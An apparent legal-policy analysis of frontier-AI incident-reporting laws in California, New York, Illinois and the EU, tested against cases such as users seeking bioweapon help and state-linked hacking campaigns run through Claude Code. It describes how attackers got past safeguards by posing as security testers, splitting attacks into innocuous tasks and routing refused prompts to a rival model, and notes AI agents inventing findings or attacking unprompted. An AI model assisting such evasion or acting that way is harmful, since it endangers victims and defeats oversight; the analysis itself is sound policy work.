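| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
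| Publicly accessible information | No exclusion | Excluded |

Only the lower casualty figure widened the definition. For misuse, removing "assist in" narrowed it most, since most people who use a model for hacking use it as an assistant. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for fraud. A scam that takes $2 billion from a hundred thousand people over a year is plainly one scheme but hard to call a single incident, and a developer could now treat each victim's loss separately.

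According to the committee's September analysis, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. One of the concessions listed in the analysis narrowed incident reporting by limiting some categories "to those that actually result in harm".

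### How much harm there must be

Suppose a man releases a nerve agent on a crowded train after a model gave him expert-level help, and twelve people are badly hurt but survive. The attack could easily have killed a hundred. Whether the developer must report it depends on the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, the harm itself must pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, so twelve injuries would not be enough. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm on that scale, and it materialises only if such harm occurs.

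Arnold and Llerena adopt the narrow reading. They write that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from "bodily injury" to the level in the definition of catastrophic risk. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, seemed to share this view at a hearing on 10 August 2026. In the transcript, published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she listed injury or death to 50 people, or a billion dollars, among the conditions for a report. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, who had just told the committee that a recent OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold, did not object. This exchange is fairly weak evidence of what the law means, because her list was part of a question about something else and omitted the categories for which a single injury, or no harm at all, is enough.

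The background paper for the same hearing, California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarises reportable incidents as those causing "death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages". That matches the narrow reading for property, but the summary gives no number for deaths or injuries, perhaps only because it merges the four categories into one phrase.

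On the wide reading, the harm must come from a catastrophic risk but need not itself be catastrophic. The developer would have to report the train attack because it hurt people and carried a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths. No published commentary seems to argue for this reading outright. Some summaries leave the question open by staying close to the statute's wording. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, for example, refers to "a materialization of catastrophic risks".

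The best support for the wide reading is an example in the committee's September analysis. According to the analysis, developers must alert law enforcement to a critical incident "such as the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". A company could detect this long before 50 people had died. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this example would also cover a weapon that has been built and not yet used. Such a weapon has harmed nobody, and the statute requires harm on either reading. The committee's staff may have chosen the example carelessly, and a court might discount it for that reason.

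The grammar also favours the wide reading. In "harm resulting from the materialization", the harm is a consequence of the materialisation. If the materialisation already consisted of more than 50 deaths, the reportable harm would have to result from those deaths, which the drafters can't have intended. The phrase makes more sense if the risk materialises when the dangerous event happens and the harm is whatever follows. The drafters also attached no minimum size to the word "harm".

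Other evidence favors the narrow reading, under which the harm must actually reach the threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk is built around the size of the harm, and the wide reading makes little use of that size because the harm never has to reach it. The drafting history also supports the narrow reading, since lawmakers deliberately removed property damage from the loss-of-control category. On the wide reading, a developer would still have to report a model that evaded control and did $1,000 of damage, as long as it might foreseeably have done $1 billion. That result would probably surprise legislators who had just narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. The wide reading is also harder to apply, because a developer has to estimate the harm that might have happened instead of just counting the harm that did.

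The law's purpose favours the wide reading. The legislature's findings describe incident reports as a way to keep authorities "informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Arnold and Llerena take the narrow reading to be the law, but complain that governments would learn nothing new from reports limited to massive damage or loss of life. A court that gave weight to the findings could treat that complaint as a reason to avoid the narrow reading where the statute's wording allows.

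The wording is therefore more evenly balanced than the commentary suggests. A developer that did not report the train attack would have a respectable defence, partly because the committee's chair has spoken as if the threshold applied and the agency did not object. Cal OES's public page on the law lists the reports it accepts but does not say how the agency interprets the definition. But Snow told the hearing that the agency had briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations, so the companies may know more about its view than the public does.

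The choice between the two readings matters in only some cases. If an unsupervised agent steals $3 million from a few accounts, with no realistic prospect of reaching $1 billion, the theft is not reportable under either reading. If the agent attacks a national payment network and the bank stops it after $20 million in losses, the attack may be reportable, but only under the wide reading. A stabbing planned with a chatbot is not reportable under either, because it involves none of the listed kinds of model conduct. In the EU, by contrast, one hospitalized victim could be enough for an event to count as a serious incident.

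### The same definition in New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the 2025 text, repeats California's four kinds of incident, casualty and damage figures, listed conduct and exclusions nearly word for word. A separate section excludes lost equity value from property damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also finds that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's legislative findings omit California's statement that catastrophic risks can come from both "malicious uses and malfunctions", but this does not change the operative provisions.

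The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 also contains both definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law has the same exclusions as the California and New York laws. Arnold and Llerena describe the term "critical safety incident" as identical in all three states.

All three states' laws therefore leave "cyberattack" and "loss of control" undefined and do not make clear how much harm is enough. A court ruling in one state would not bind the others, though lawyers would certainly cite it. New York may be the first to settle some of these points, because its new office has broad power to make rules under the Act. SB 53 gives Cal OES a much narrower power over incident reporting, which is to designate equivalent federal rules. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers which models and developers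 the law applies to, but not what counts as an incident. If New York's office adopted the wide reading, a developer could have to report the train attack there but have a good argument for not reporting it in California, even though both laws use the same words.

### New York's repealed "safety incident"

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have treated misuse very differently. It required large developers, meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models, to report every "safety incident" within 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a safety incident was either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four kinds of event:

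- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested;
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls, including those that limit the ability to modify a model;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

An event on this list counted only if it happened in a way that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, caused or materially enabled by the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and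 did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

The old definition did not require anyone to be hurt. If a user got round a model's safeguards and obtained a working protocol for a dangerous pathogen, the developer could have had to report it on two grounds, unauthorised use and a critical failure of controls. The transcript itself would have been the evidence of increased risk. Under the current law, the same event is reportable only if someone is harmed. The old definition would also have covered the theft of a model's weights, even before the thief used them, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

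Under the 2025 text, a human fraud ring's use of a chatbot to polish its emails would have been little evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which required either a listed type of weapon or a model acting more or less alone. The text also limited the developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer could have tried to argue from this limit that a malicious user's success showed no increased risk of critical harm in the legal sense. That argument would have been weak if the user had got through a filter that the developer could have fixed.

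The bill did not define "unauthorized use", which could mean someone using a stolen account or any customer breaking the terms of service. It also did not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A cautious company might have reported hundreds of banned accounts a year, while a less cautious one reported almost none.

The criticism that led to the repeal was mostly broader than this. After technology companies lobbied against the 2025 bill, Governor Hochul sought a text closer to California's and signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported critics' warnings that the bill could slow innovation and fracture national policy. Morrison Foerster sees the amendment's practical benefit as easier compliance for companies that operate in several states. That is a good argument for a common definition, but it does not show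 that the definition had to be California's. The duty to report dangerous misuse before anyone was hurt seems to have disappeared because New York replaced the whole text, not because anyone had shown that the duty was unworkable.

Arnold and Llerena now recommend something similar to what New York gave up. They would base reporting on how much an event changes the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include events that demonstrate failures of safety or security, or advanced capabilities in biology and hacking.

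## Case: a user seeks help with a weapon and is blocked

In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case. As far as the company knew, no other firm had published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

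The classifier stopped every exchange tied to the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the military connection worried it. Its investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The operator returned within days and the research continued. Claude later helped edit some of the research's written results.

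Nobody has shown that this was weapons work, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm. Similar research could lead to better vaccines. The scientists' purpose could matter legally, because California's SB 53 refers to a biological weapon without defining the term. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, prohibits holding biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. If a court borrowed that approach, the altered virus would be a weapon only if someone wanted it for hostile use. A developer can seldom tell from a transcript whether someone does, and in Anthropic's experience, users who openly state a malicious aim tend to be less sophisticated.

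### How the answer changes with the harm

In this case, a user with a clearly hostile purpose asks a frontier model for help with a weapon and is blocked. All these laws cover the model's developer. The table shows when the developer would have to report. The state laws have two columns because it is unsettled whether the harm itself must be catastrophic in scale (the narrow reading) or only the risk must be (the wide reading).

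| What happens | EU AI Act | State laws, narrow reading | State laws, wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses and the company closes the account | No report | No report | No report |
| The model gives real help before the ban, with no known harm | No report | No report | No report |
| One person later dies of poisoning | Report if the model's help contributed | No report | Report only if the attack could foreseeably have caused more than 50 casualties and the other conditions are met |
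| More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury | Report if the model's help contributed | Report if the help was expert-level, concerned a listed type of weapon and was not publicly accessible in similar form | Same as the narrow reading |

### Refusals, and help with no known harm

If the model refuses completely, there is nothing to report, and the case may not even count as a near miss, since the user is no closer to an attack. But refusals are often less complete than they look. Anthropic also found a researcher planning experiments on bird flu who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the company's stronger models had confined the work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help.

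That is good for safety, but if safeguards push dangerous users towards smaller models below the state laws' training threshold, the reporting duty doesn't cover anything those models contribute, however serious the resulting harm. This is less likely in the EU, where the threshold is lower.

OpenAI's experience is closer to the second row of the table. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make bioweapons and poisons. Most of the requests concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to the newspaper's sources. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds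 that the law did not require the company to tell them.

The law would not require a report today either, even though SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty now apply. Both the EU definition and this part of the state definition require harm, and a recipe causes none until someone uses it. New York's repealed definition of "safety incident" could have covered the most serious of these exchanges.

OpenAI could hardly have known what each of hundreds of users did next, so "no known harm" is fairly weak evidence that no harm occurred. If a victim turns up a year later, someone must still be able to connect the death to the conversation. In the European Commission's text of the EU Code of Practice, the recitals warn that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident, and they call for record-keeping beforehand. The state laws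 set no rule for keeping a banned user's logs. Sometimes there are no logs to keep. The platform in Anthropic's case, for example, used a service under which the provider does not retain what users write.

### One death

If one of those users fatally poisons someone, the answer changes in the EU. Article 3(49) of the AI Act requires only that the model's help contributed to the death, even if the help was not expert-level and the poison does not count as a weapon.

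If the model refused and the user learned the method elsewhere, its developer has nothing to report. This is awkward when the company that must report knows less about the user than the one that refused. Suppose Claude refuses a poisoner's questions and a rival's model answers them. The rival must report what happened, but it may have only a few ordinary-looking prompts to go on, while Anthropic may know exactly who the user is and what they wanted without having to report it.

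In the US, a single death is never enough on the narrow reading, while on the wide reading it depends on what else could have happened. For example, a nerve agent attack on a crowd could qualify on the wide reading even if only one person died, but poisoning a spouse's drink would not.

The poisoned drink may not count as a chemical weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law against chemical weapons did not cover a woman who spread toxic chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, causing a minor burn. The case concerned a different statute, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

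A recent American case comes close to this. Police in North Carolina arrested a woman for attempted murder, and The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reports the allegation that she consulted the chatbot before trying to poison her husband's drink. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* reports that the husband has since sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped her draw up a detailed plan. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police. If the allegations are true, California's law would not have required a report even if the husband had died. If the same thing had happened in the EU, his death would have required a report, and an injury that put him in hospital probably would have too.

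### More than fifty casualties

Under both readings of the state laws, more than 50 casualties is enough harm, but exactly 50 is not. Very few biological attacks would have qualified. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) counts a few dozen since 1970, most of them fairly small, such as the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars, making 751 people ill and putting 45 in hospital. If a hospital stay is a fair measure of serious injury, that attack also falls short. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people and badly hurt dozens more, would probably have qualified.

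The numbers are small partly because attackers outside governments need specialised expertise, controlled substances and proper facilities, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, which draws on UN and EU work. A capable model could supply some of the expertise but not the substances or facilities.

The authorities would know about an attack on this scale, but they might not know that a model had helped. Arnold and Llerena therefore somewhat overstate their complaint that governments learn nothing new from such reports. A report could be the first sign that the same model might be helping other attackers.

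The developer would still have to decide whether its model's help was "expert-level". Futurism reported that Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's head of trust, safety policy and enforcement, told the New York Times there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. Futurism also cites a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, which found that models released in 2024 could already contribute meaningfully to biological weapons development by guiding laypeople through the process. Sanderford's distinction is reasonable for most transcripts, but much harder to rely on once a user has acted on the text and people have died.

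The Journal found that ChatGPT pitched some instructions at the level of a high school student. Such instructions could still be expert-level help, because "expert-level" describes the assistance and not the person who receives it. Simplifying a difficult procedure for a beginner can take more expertise than reciting it to a specialist.

The limits on weapon type and public information exclude other attacks. Pearl recounts a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. Pearl adds that a good book on the subject would probably have helped as much. However many people died, that advice would not be reportable under this part of the state laws, because a motorcycle is not one of the listed weapons. The EU has no exception for information that a book could have provided, so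 deaths in such an attack could count, if deaths outside the EU count at all.

The casualties must also come from a single incident. Poisoning 60 people to death one at a time over several years probably would not count as one. A single release of a pathogen that spreads for months presumably would, although the statutes don't say so. On the narrow reading, the developer would have no duty to report the pathogen release until casualties passed 50, even if it had known from the first week that its model was involved.

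### The gap in the 24-hour rule

California and New York both have a faster reporting rule for emergencies, but it may not cover a user who is about to attack. Under California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, once it finds that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

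Suppose that on Monday a company's reviewers find that a user has obtained real help with a nerve agent and plans to release it at a railway station on Tuesday. Although the danger is imminent, nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no critical safety incident and the 24-hour rule does not apply. The company could close the account without telling anyone and still comply with the statute.

The rule applies when one of the four listed events has already happened and more harm is coming. For example, an infection from an attack might still be spreading, or a model that has escaped control and injured someone might still be running. The rule could also apply before any injury if a model deceives its developer in a way that meets the fourth category. In these cases the rule shortens an existing deadline but does not create a general duty to warn.

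The choice between the narrow and wide readings can greatly affect when a developer must give a warning. If an attacker releases a pathogen and the first victim reaches hospital, the wide reading could require a warning within 24 hours, while there is still time to trace contacts and treat people. On the narrow reading, the developer could wait until more than 50 people were dead or seriously injured. An emergency rule that applies so late would do little to prevent those deaths, which is an argument for the wide reading. Neither reading helps with the plot at the station, where no one has been hurt.

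New York came closer to filling the gap. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the legislature's version of the RAISE Act also required companies to report when they believed a threat was imminent. Under the final text, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72-hour clock can start when a company reasonably believes that a critical safety incident "has occurred", but not when it reasonably believes that one will occur. The amended Act also repeats California's 24-hour rule, which has the same gap.

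For now, company policy fills part of this gap. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* promises to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which would cover the plot at the station. But OpenAI decides what is credible, and it can change the policy. It told the Journal that it applies a similar standard to questions about weapons. OpenAI may have been right that none of the hundreds of users in 2025 met that standard, but nobody outside the company can check.

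### Whether companies should have to report attempts

Arnold and Llerena argue that governments would want this information before mass harm occurs, and that a basic report puts little burden on a company. They also object to making a company prove that an event is dangerous before it must report, because officials often need the report to find out whether it is. This objection applies well to weapons, since a company may see nothing alarming in one user's question about one step, while a government laboratory might recognise that step as the hard part.

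Anthropic also argues that AI providers now see research that governments and international bodies have no other way to learn about, partly because users unintentionally disclose secrets to models. One researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of the agents vague. In Anthropic's view, learning about such work early gives governments time to respond through policy or, in extreme cases, through the police. Anthropic does not propose a legal duty to report it.

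The platform with the fallback adds a further reason. Anthropic could see the refused prompts and the competitor could see the ones it answered, so each might reasonably have treated its own half as minor. A government body that received reports from both could combine them, and could also notice when one person tries several companies in turn.

The main objection is that most alarms would be false. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Marple, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, says that people can set off such alarms without meaning harm, including novelists, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot will respond. But Marple also thinks a long conversation is easier to judge than a search query. The problem may be worse in biology, because dangerous and legitimate users can be doing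 the same experiments. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to know when an alarm is false. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that, according to the complaint, an automated system flagged a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, and a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake. His chats allegedly named people he was targeting, including an ex-girlfriend he later harassed. A compulsory report about weapons might have put him in a government file for the wrong reason, but it might also have led someone outside the company to read the chats.

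False alarms are also a privacy problem, since each one could give the state an innocent person's private conversation. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its cases because identifying them could expose them to harm. A confidential report would reach far fewer people than a public one, but some of those people would have the power to arrest. Marple recalls that OpenAI's investigators mainly contacted the police about child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires companies to report. That law works partly because the images, unlike a question about a toxin, are usually recognisable and illegal in themselves.

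The files could be dangerous too, because a transcript that proves a model gave away too much also contains part of a recipe and instructions for getting past the filter. Arnold and Llerena accept that worries about such information are real and want clear confidentiality rules. California already provides some protection, because a report needs only a short description of the event and is exempt from the public records law. But SB 53's requirement that Cal OES restrict access to staff with a specific need to know covers only reports about a company's internal use of its models. It would not cover a report about a customer who sought a weapon, and New York's text has the same limit.

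Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports and, in urgent cases, send a brief notice first and details later. For attempts, that would meet most of the objections. A government could learn a good deal from a quarterly count of serious attempts, with a note of which safeguards failed, without receiving names or recipes. But such a count would not stop the attack at the station, because the police would need a name and an address that night. A narrow duty to report credible and imminent threats, close to what OpenAI already promises, would suit that case better and produce far fewer false alarms than a duty to report every attempt.

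Neither measure would catch a user who moves from one company to another, because matching accounts requires the identifying details that anonymous reports leave out. Companies can share those details, as Anthropic did with some of its findings in May, but these laws don't require it.

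## Case: a state-linked hacking campaign is cut short

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. The main account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), lists roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into "a handful" of them. It gave no exact dates for the bans or notices and did not name the authorities.

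The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and handed them to several instances of Claude. The model surveyed networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

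### Which laws applied in September 2025

None of the US state laws was in force yet. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, at about the time Anthropic's investigation ended, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic therefore had no duty to tell California what it had found. But the 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and AGORA's copy of the statute sets no earliest date for the misuse that led to the incident. If the group used its access in 2026 to do damage on the scale the law requires, and Anthropic learned of it, Anthropic could then have a duty to report it.

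The EU's reporting duty had applied for about six weeks, but the Commission could not yet enforce it and had not issued a reporting form. It published one on 4 November 2025, weeks after the bans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

It is also unclear whether the duty covered the model involved. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and Anthropic did not say which Claude model the hackers used. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* cited Claude 4 Opus as an example of an advanced model on the EU market. If the hackers used that model, Anthropic could argue that it had almost two more years to comply. It could not make that argument for a model released in August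 2025 or later.

The Commission might argue that a report not filed in 2025 is still overdue, and that it can therefore fine the provider now. A court might well refuse to let the Commission punish an omission that began before it had the power to impose fines.

### Whether a few approvals count as human oversight

If Anthropic discovered the same campaign today, and the model was large enough to count as a frontier model, the cyberattack would count under the state laws only if the model itself had acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

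People chose GTG-1002's targets, then decided whether to go from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to move deeper inside, and what data to take and keep. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to take.

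These approvals probably take the campaign outside the wording of the definition. Oversight, intervention and supervision are alternatives, so any one of them is enough if it is meaningful. Someone who can refuse permission to attack has at least some oversight. The hackers also had to check Claude's work, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work. The Wall Street Journal reported that a human would occasionally tell Claude that something didn't look right and ask if it was sure, which goes beyond automatic approval.

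The history of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. In the July 2025 draft, the test for crimes such as extortion was limited human intervention, which fairly describes how GTG-1002 worked. Lawmakers replaced that test with a stricter one, "no meaningful" oversight, and applied it to cyberattacks too. A court would therefore hesitate to read the new test as if it still meant "limited".

The opposing argument depends on the word "meaningful", which would be pointless if any human involvement were enough. At the campaign's peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, too many for anyone to follow. A person who approves an attack and comes back hours later to look at the results has also authorised the conduct without supervising it. A court that accepted this argument would look at the periods between approvals, when Claude moved through a victim's network and chose on its own which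 passwords to try where. It could find that this conduct was unsupervised even if the campaign as a whole was not.

In any case, choosing the target shouldn't count as oversight. Every attack that a user commissions starts with an instruction from the user. If that instruction were enough, this part of the definition would cover only models that attack on their own initiative, and would add little to the separate provision on models evading control.

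Anthropic's descriptions can support either side. A heading in its report refers to autonomous operations "with human supervision", while the summary describes intrusions "with minimal human oversight". Neither phrase was a legal judgement. A company has reason to stress the model's autonomy when warning the public about a new threat, and to stress human involvement when deciding whether it must file a report.

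GTG-1002 probably falls narrowly outside the definition, because the approvals, though brief, determined whether an attack went ahead and what the hackers stole.

#### A harder case from 2026

A later campaign comes closer to requiring a report. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group it calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and SB 53 was in force for nearly all of that period. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The agents also set up and ran much of the phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up access. The human operator stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

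The most autonomous part of the operation, rewriting malware, is also the part the statute least clearly covers. Nobody seems to have approved each round of rewriting, so it may well have had no meaningful oversight, but it is doubtful that such preparation is itself a "cyberattack". During the intrusions, Claude ran commands on victims' systems under the group's direction, and people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

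Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) summarised Anthropic's findings as showing that humans in such operations were often "overseers rather than hands-on operators". If that is accurate, many of these attacks fall outside the definition, because an overseer presumably provides oversight. That would be an odd result for a law meant to track advanced capabilities, since a hacker who only oversees relies on the model far more than one who types the commands.

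As models improve, more attacks will probably meet the oversight test even if the law doesn't change. In 2025, Anthropic considered Claude's invented findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and hackers have less reason to check a model that makes fewer mistakes. By September 2026, the company had seen GTG-1002's methods spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone.

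#### What the developer can see

The test also depends on the model's share of the work, which the developer can only infer. Anthropic estimated Claude's share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, because it could see what reached the model but not who or what sent it. A ten-minute pause might mean that someone was reading Claude's findings carefully or was away, and the approval that followed might have come from a person or a script.

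New York's law works somewhat better here because a reasonable belief is enough to start its deadline. California's deadline starts on "discovering" an incident, which a developer could read as requiring something closer to certainty. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. If the department makes rules under the Act, it has the experience to define "meaningful" for a hacking campaign.

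### Why the damage threshold matters more

Even if nobody had approved anything, GTG-1002 would probably not have been reportable in California. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, so on the narrow reading the campaign would have had to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss in a single incident. If "a handful" means five organisations, they would have had to lose an average of more than $200 million each, even if their losses can be added together. Anthropic published no estimate of the losses.

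Espionage also fits this measure badly, because the victim still has its files after a spy copies them and nothing stops working. SB 53 counts intangible property, so a company could argue that its trade secrets lost much of their value once a competitor's government had them, but estimating that loss within 15 days would be very difficult. A government agency would have an even harder time, because the harm from losing a diplomatic or military secret is mostly not property damage. The worst result of a successful spying campaign might therefore add nothing to the total.

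The wide reading requires only some harm, provided that it came from a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. GTG-1002 arguably posed such a risk because its targets included chemical companies, and someone with control of a chemical plant's systems could kill many people. But Anthropic did not say whether any chemical company was breached, and the hackers were collecting intelligence, not trying to cause an accident, so the bare possibility of sabotage is a weak basis for calling the risk "material".

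GTG-20006 copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also targeted the Ukrainian government and military. Stolen drone technology could foreseeably help one army kill the other's soldiers, but a developer would still have to connect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one theft, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that. On the wide reading, the developer would need to show only a risk of those casualties, but the risk would still have to arise from a single incident in which the model acted without meaningful oversight.

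Autonomy without large-scale damage doesn't seem to be enough either. Mission Local reported that the OpenAI incident Cal OES placed below the threshold was the attack on Hugging Face, which no person had told the agents to carry out.

### What EU law requires for each group of victims

The EU definition has no test of human oversight, so the approvals are irrelevant. It also sets no minimum for total damage. Whether the campaign meets the definition depends on what happened to each target, and on whether a serious cybersecurity breach counts by itself or only when it causes one of the Act's four harms. The table assumes that the Act covers the model and that the harm is within the Act's territorial reach.

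| What happened to the target | Only the four harms count | Any serious breach involving the model also counts |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers never got in | No report | No report |
| The hackers got in and copied data | Probably no report | Report within five days |
| An attack stopped critical infrastructure, and the operator fully restored it | No report unless it caused another listed harm | Report within five days |
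| An attack disrupted critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly | Report within two days | Report within two days |

Under an intermediate reading, only breaches of the provider's own model or infrastructure count. Nobody broke into Anthropic's systems in this campaign, so this reading gives the same answers as counting only the four harms.

The hackers probably never breached most of the 30 targets. The Code mentions "cyberattacks" only as an example of a serious breach that the model's involvement "led to", so an attack that didn't get in doesn't qualify, even though ordinary speech would still call it a cyberattack. The failed attempts may still be near misses, and if another part of the campaign required a report, the AI Office might learn about them from the later, fuller version of that report.

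Press accounts can blur the difference between targets and victims. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the Russian-aligned campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure is for organisations the group targeted, some of which may have appeared only in its planning or early surveys. Deciding whether the misuse must be reported requires the number of actual victims, which is smaller.

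**Organisations that lost data.** The answer depends on which reading applies. If only the four harms count, quiet copying doesn't fit easily, because it disrupts no infrastructure, injures nobody and is hard to call harm to property. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems lists the permanence of damage and its wider effects as relevant factors, and a stolen secret can't be made secret again. But the owner can still use the copied files, which counts against serious harm under the draft's main test.

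That leaves the infringement of fundamental rights through the theft of personal data. The GDPR's rule on monitoring is easier to apply to spying than to extortion, so spying fits better in that respect. GTG-20006 took over WhatsApp accounts, gained access to live camera streams and collected data from hotel guests' devices, all of which looks like monitoring. But its largest reported haul of personal data, more than 300,000 national identity records, came from a government body in North Africa, and its most frequent targets were in Ukraine, both outside the EU. A foreign government would also argue, perhaps successfully, that the GDPR does not bind its spies.

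If serious breaches count separately, the case is much simpler. Intrusions into large technology companies and government agencies are surely serious, and Claude's involvement led directly to them. In its summary of the Code's deadlines, act legal lists a serious cybersecurity breach as its own reporting category, although it does not discuss the narrower reading. The five-day deadline, counted from when Anthropic knew that Claude had been involved in a successful intrusion, could have passed before Anthropic finished mapping the campaign. The Code allows for this by letting signatories send an initial report and fill in the gaps later.

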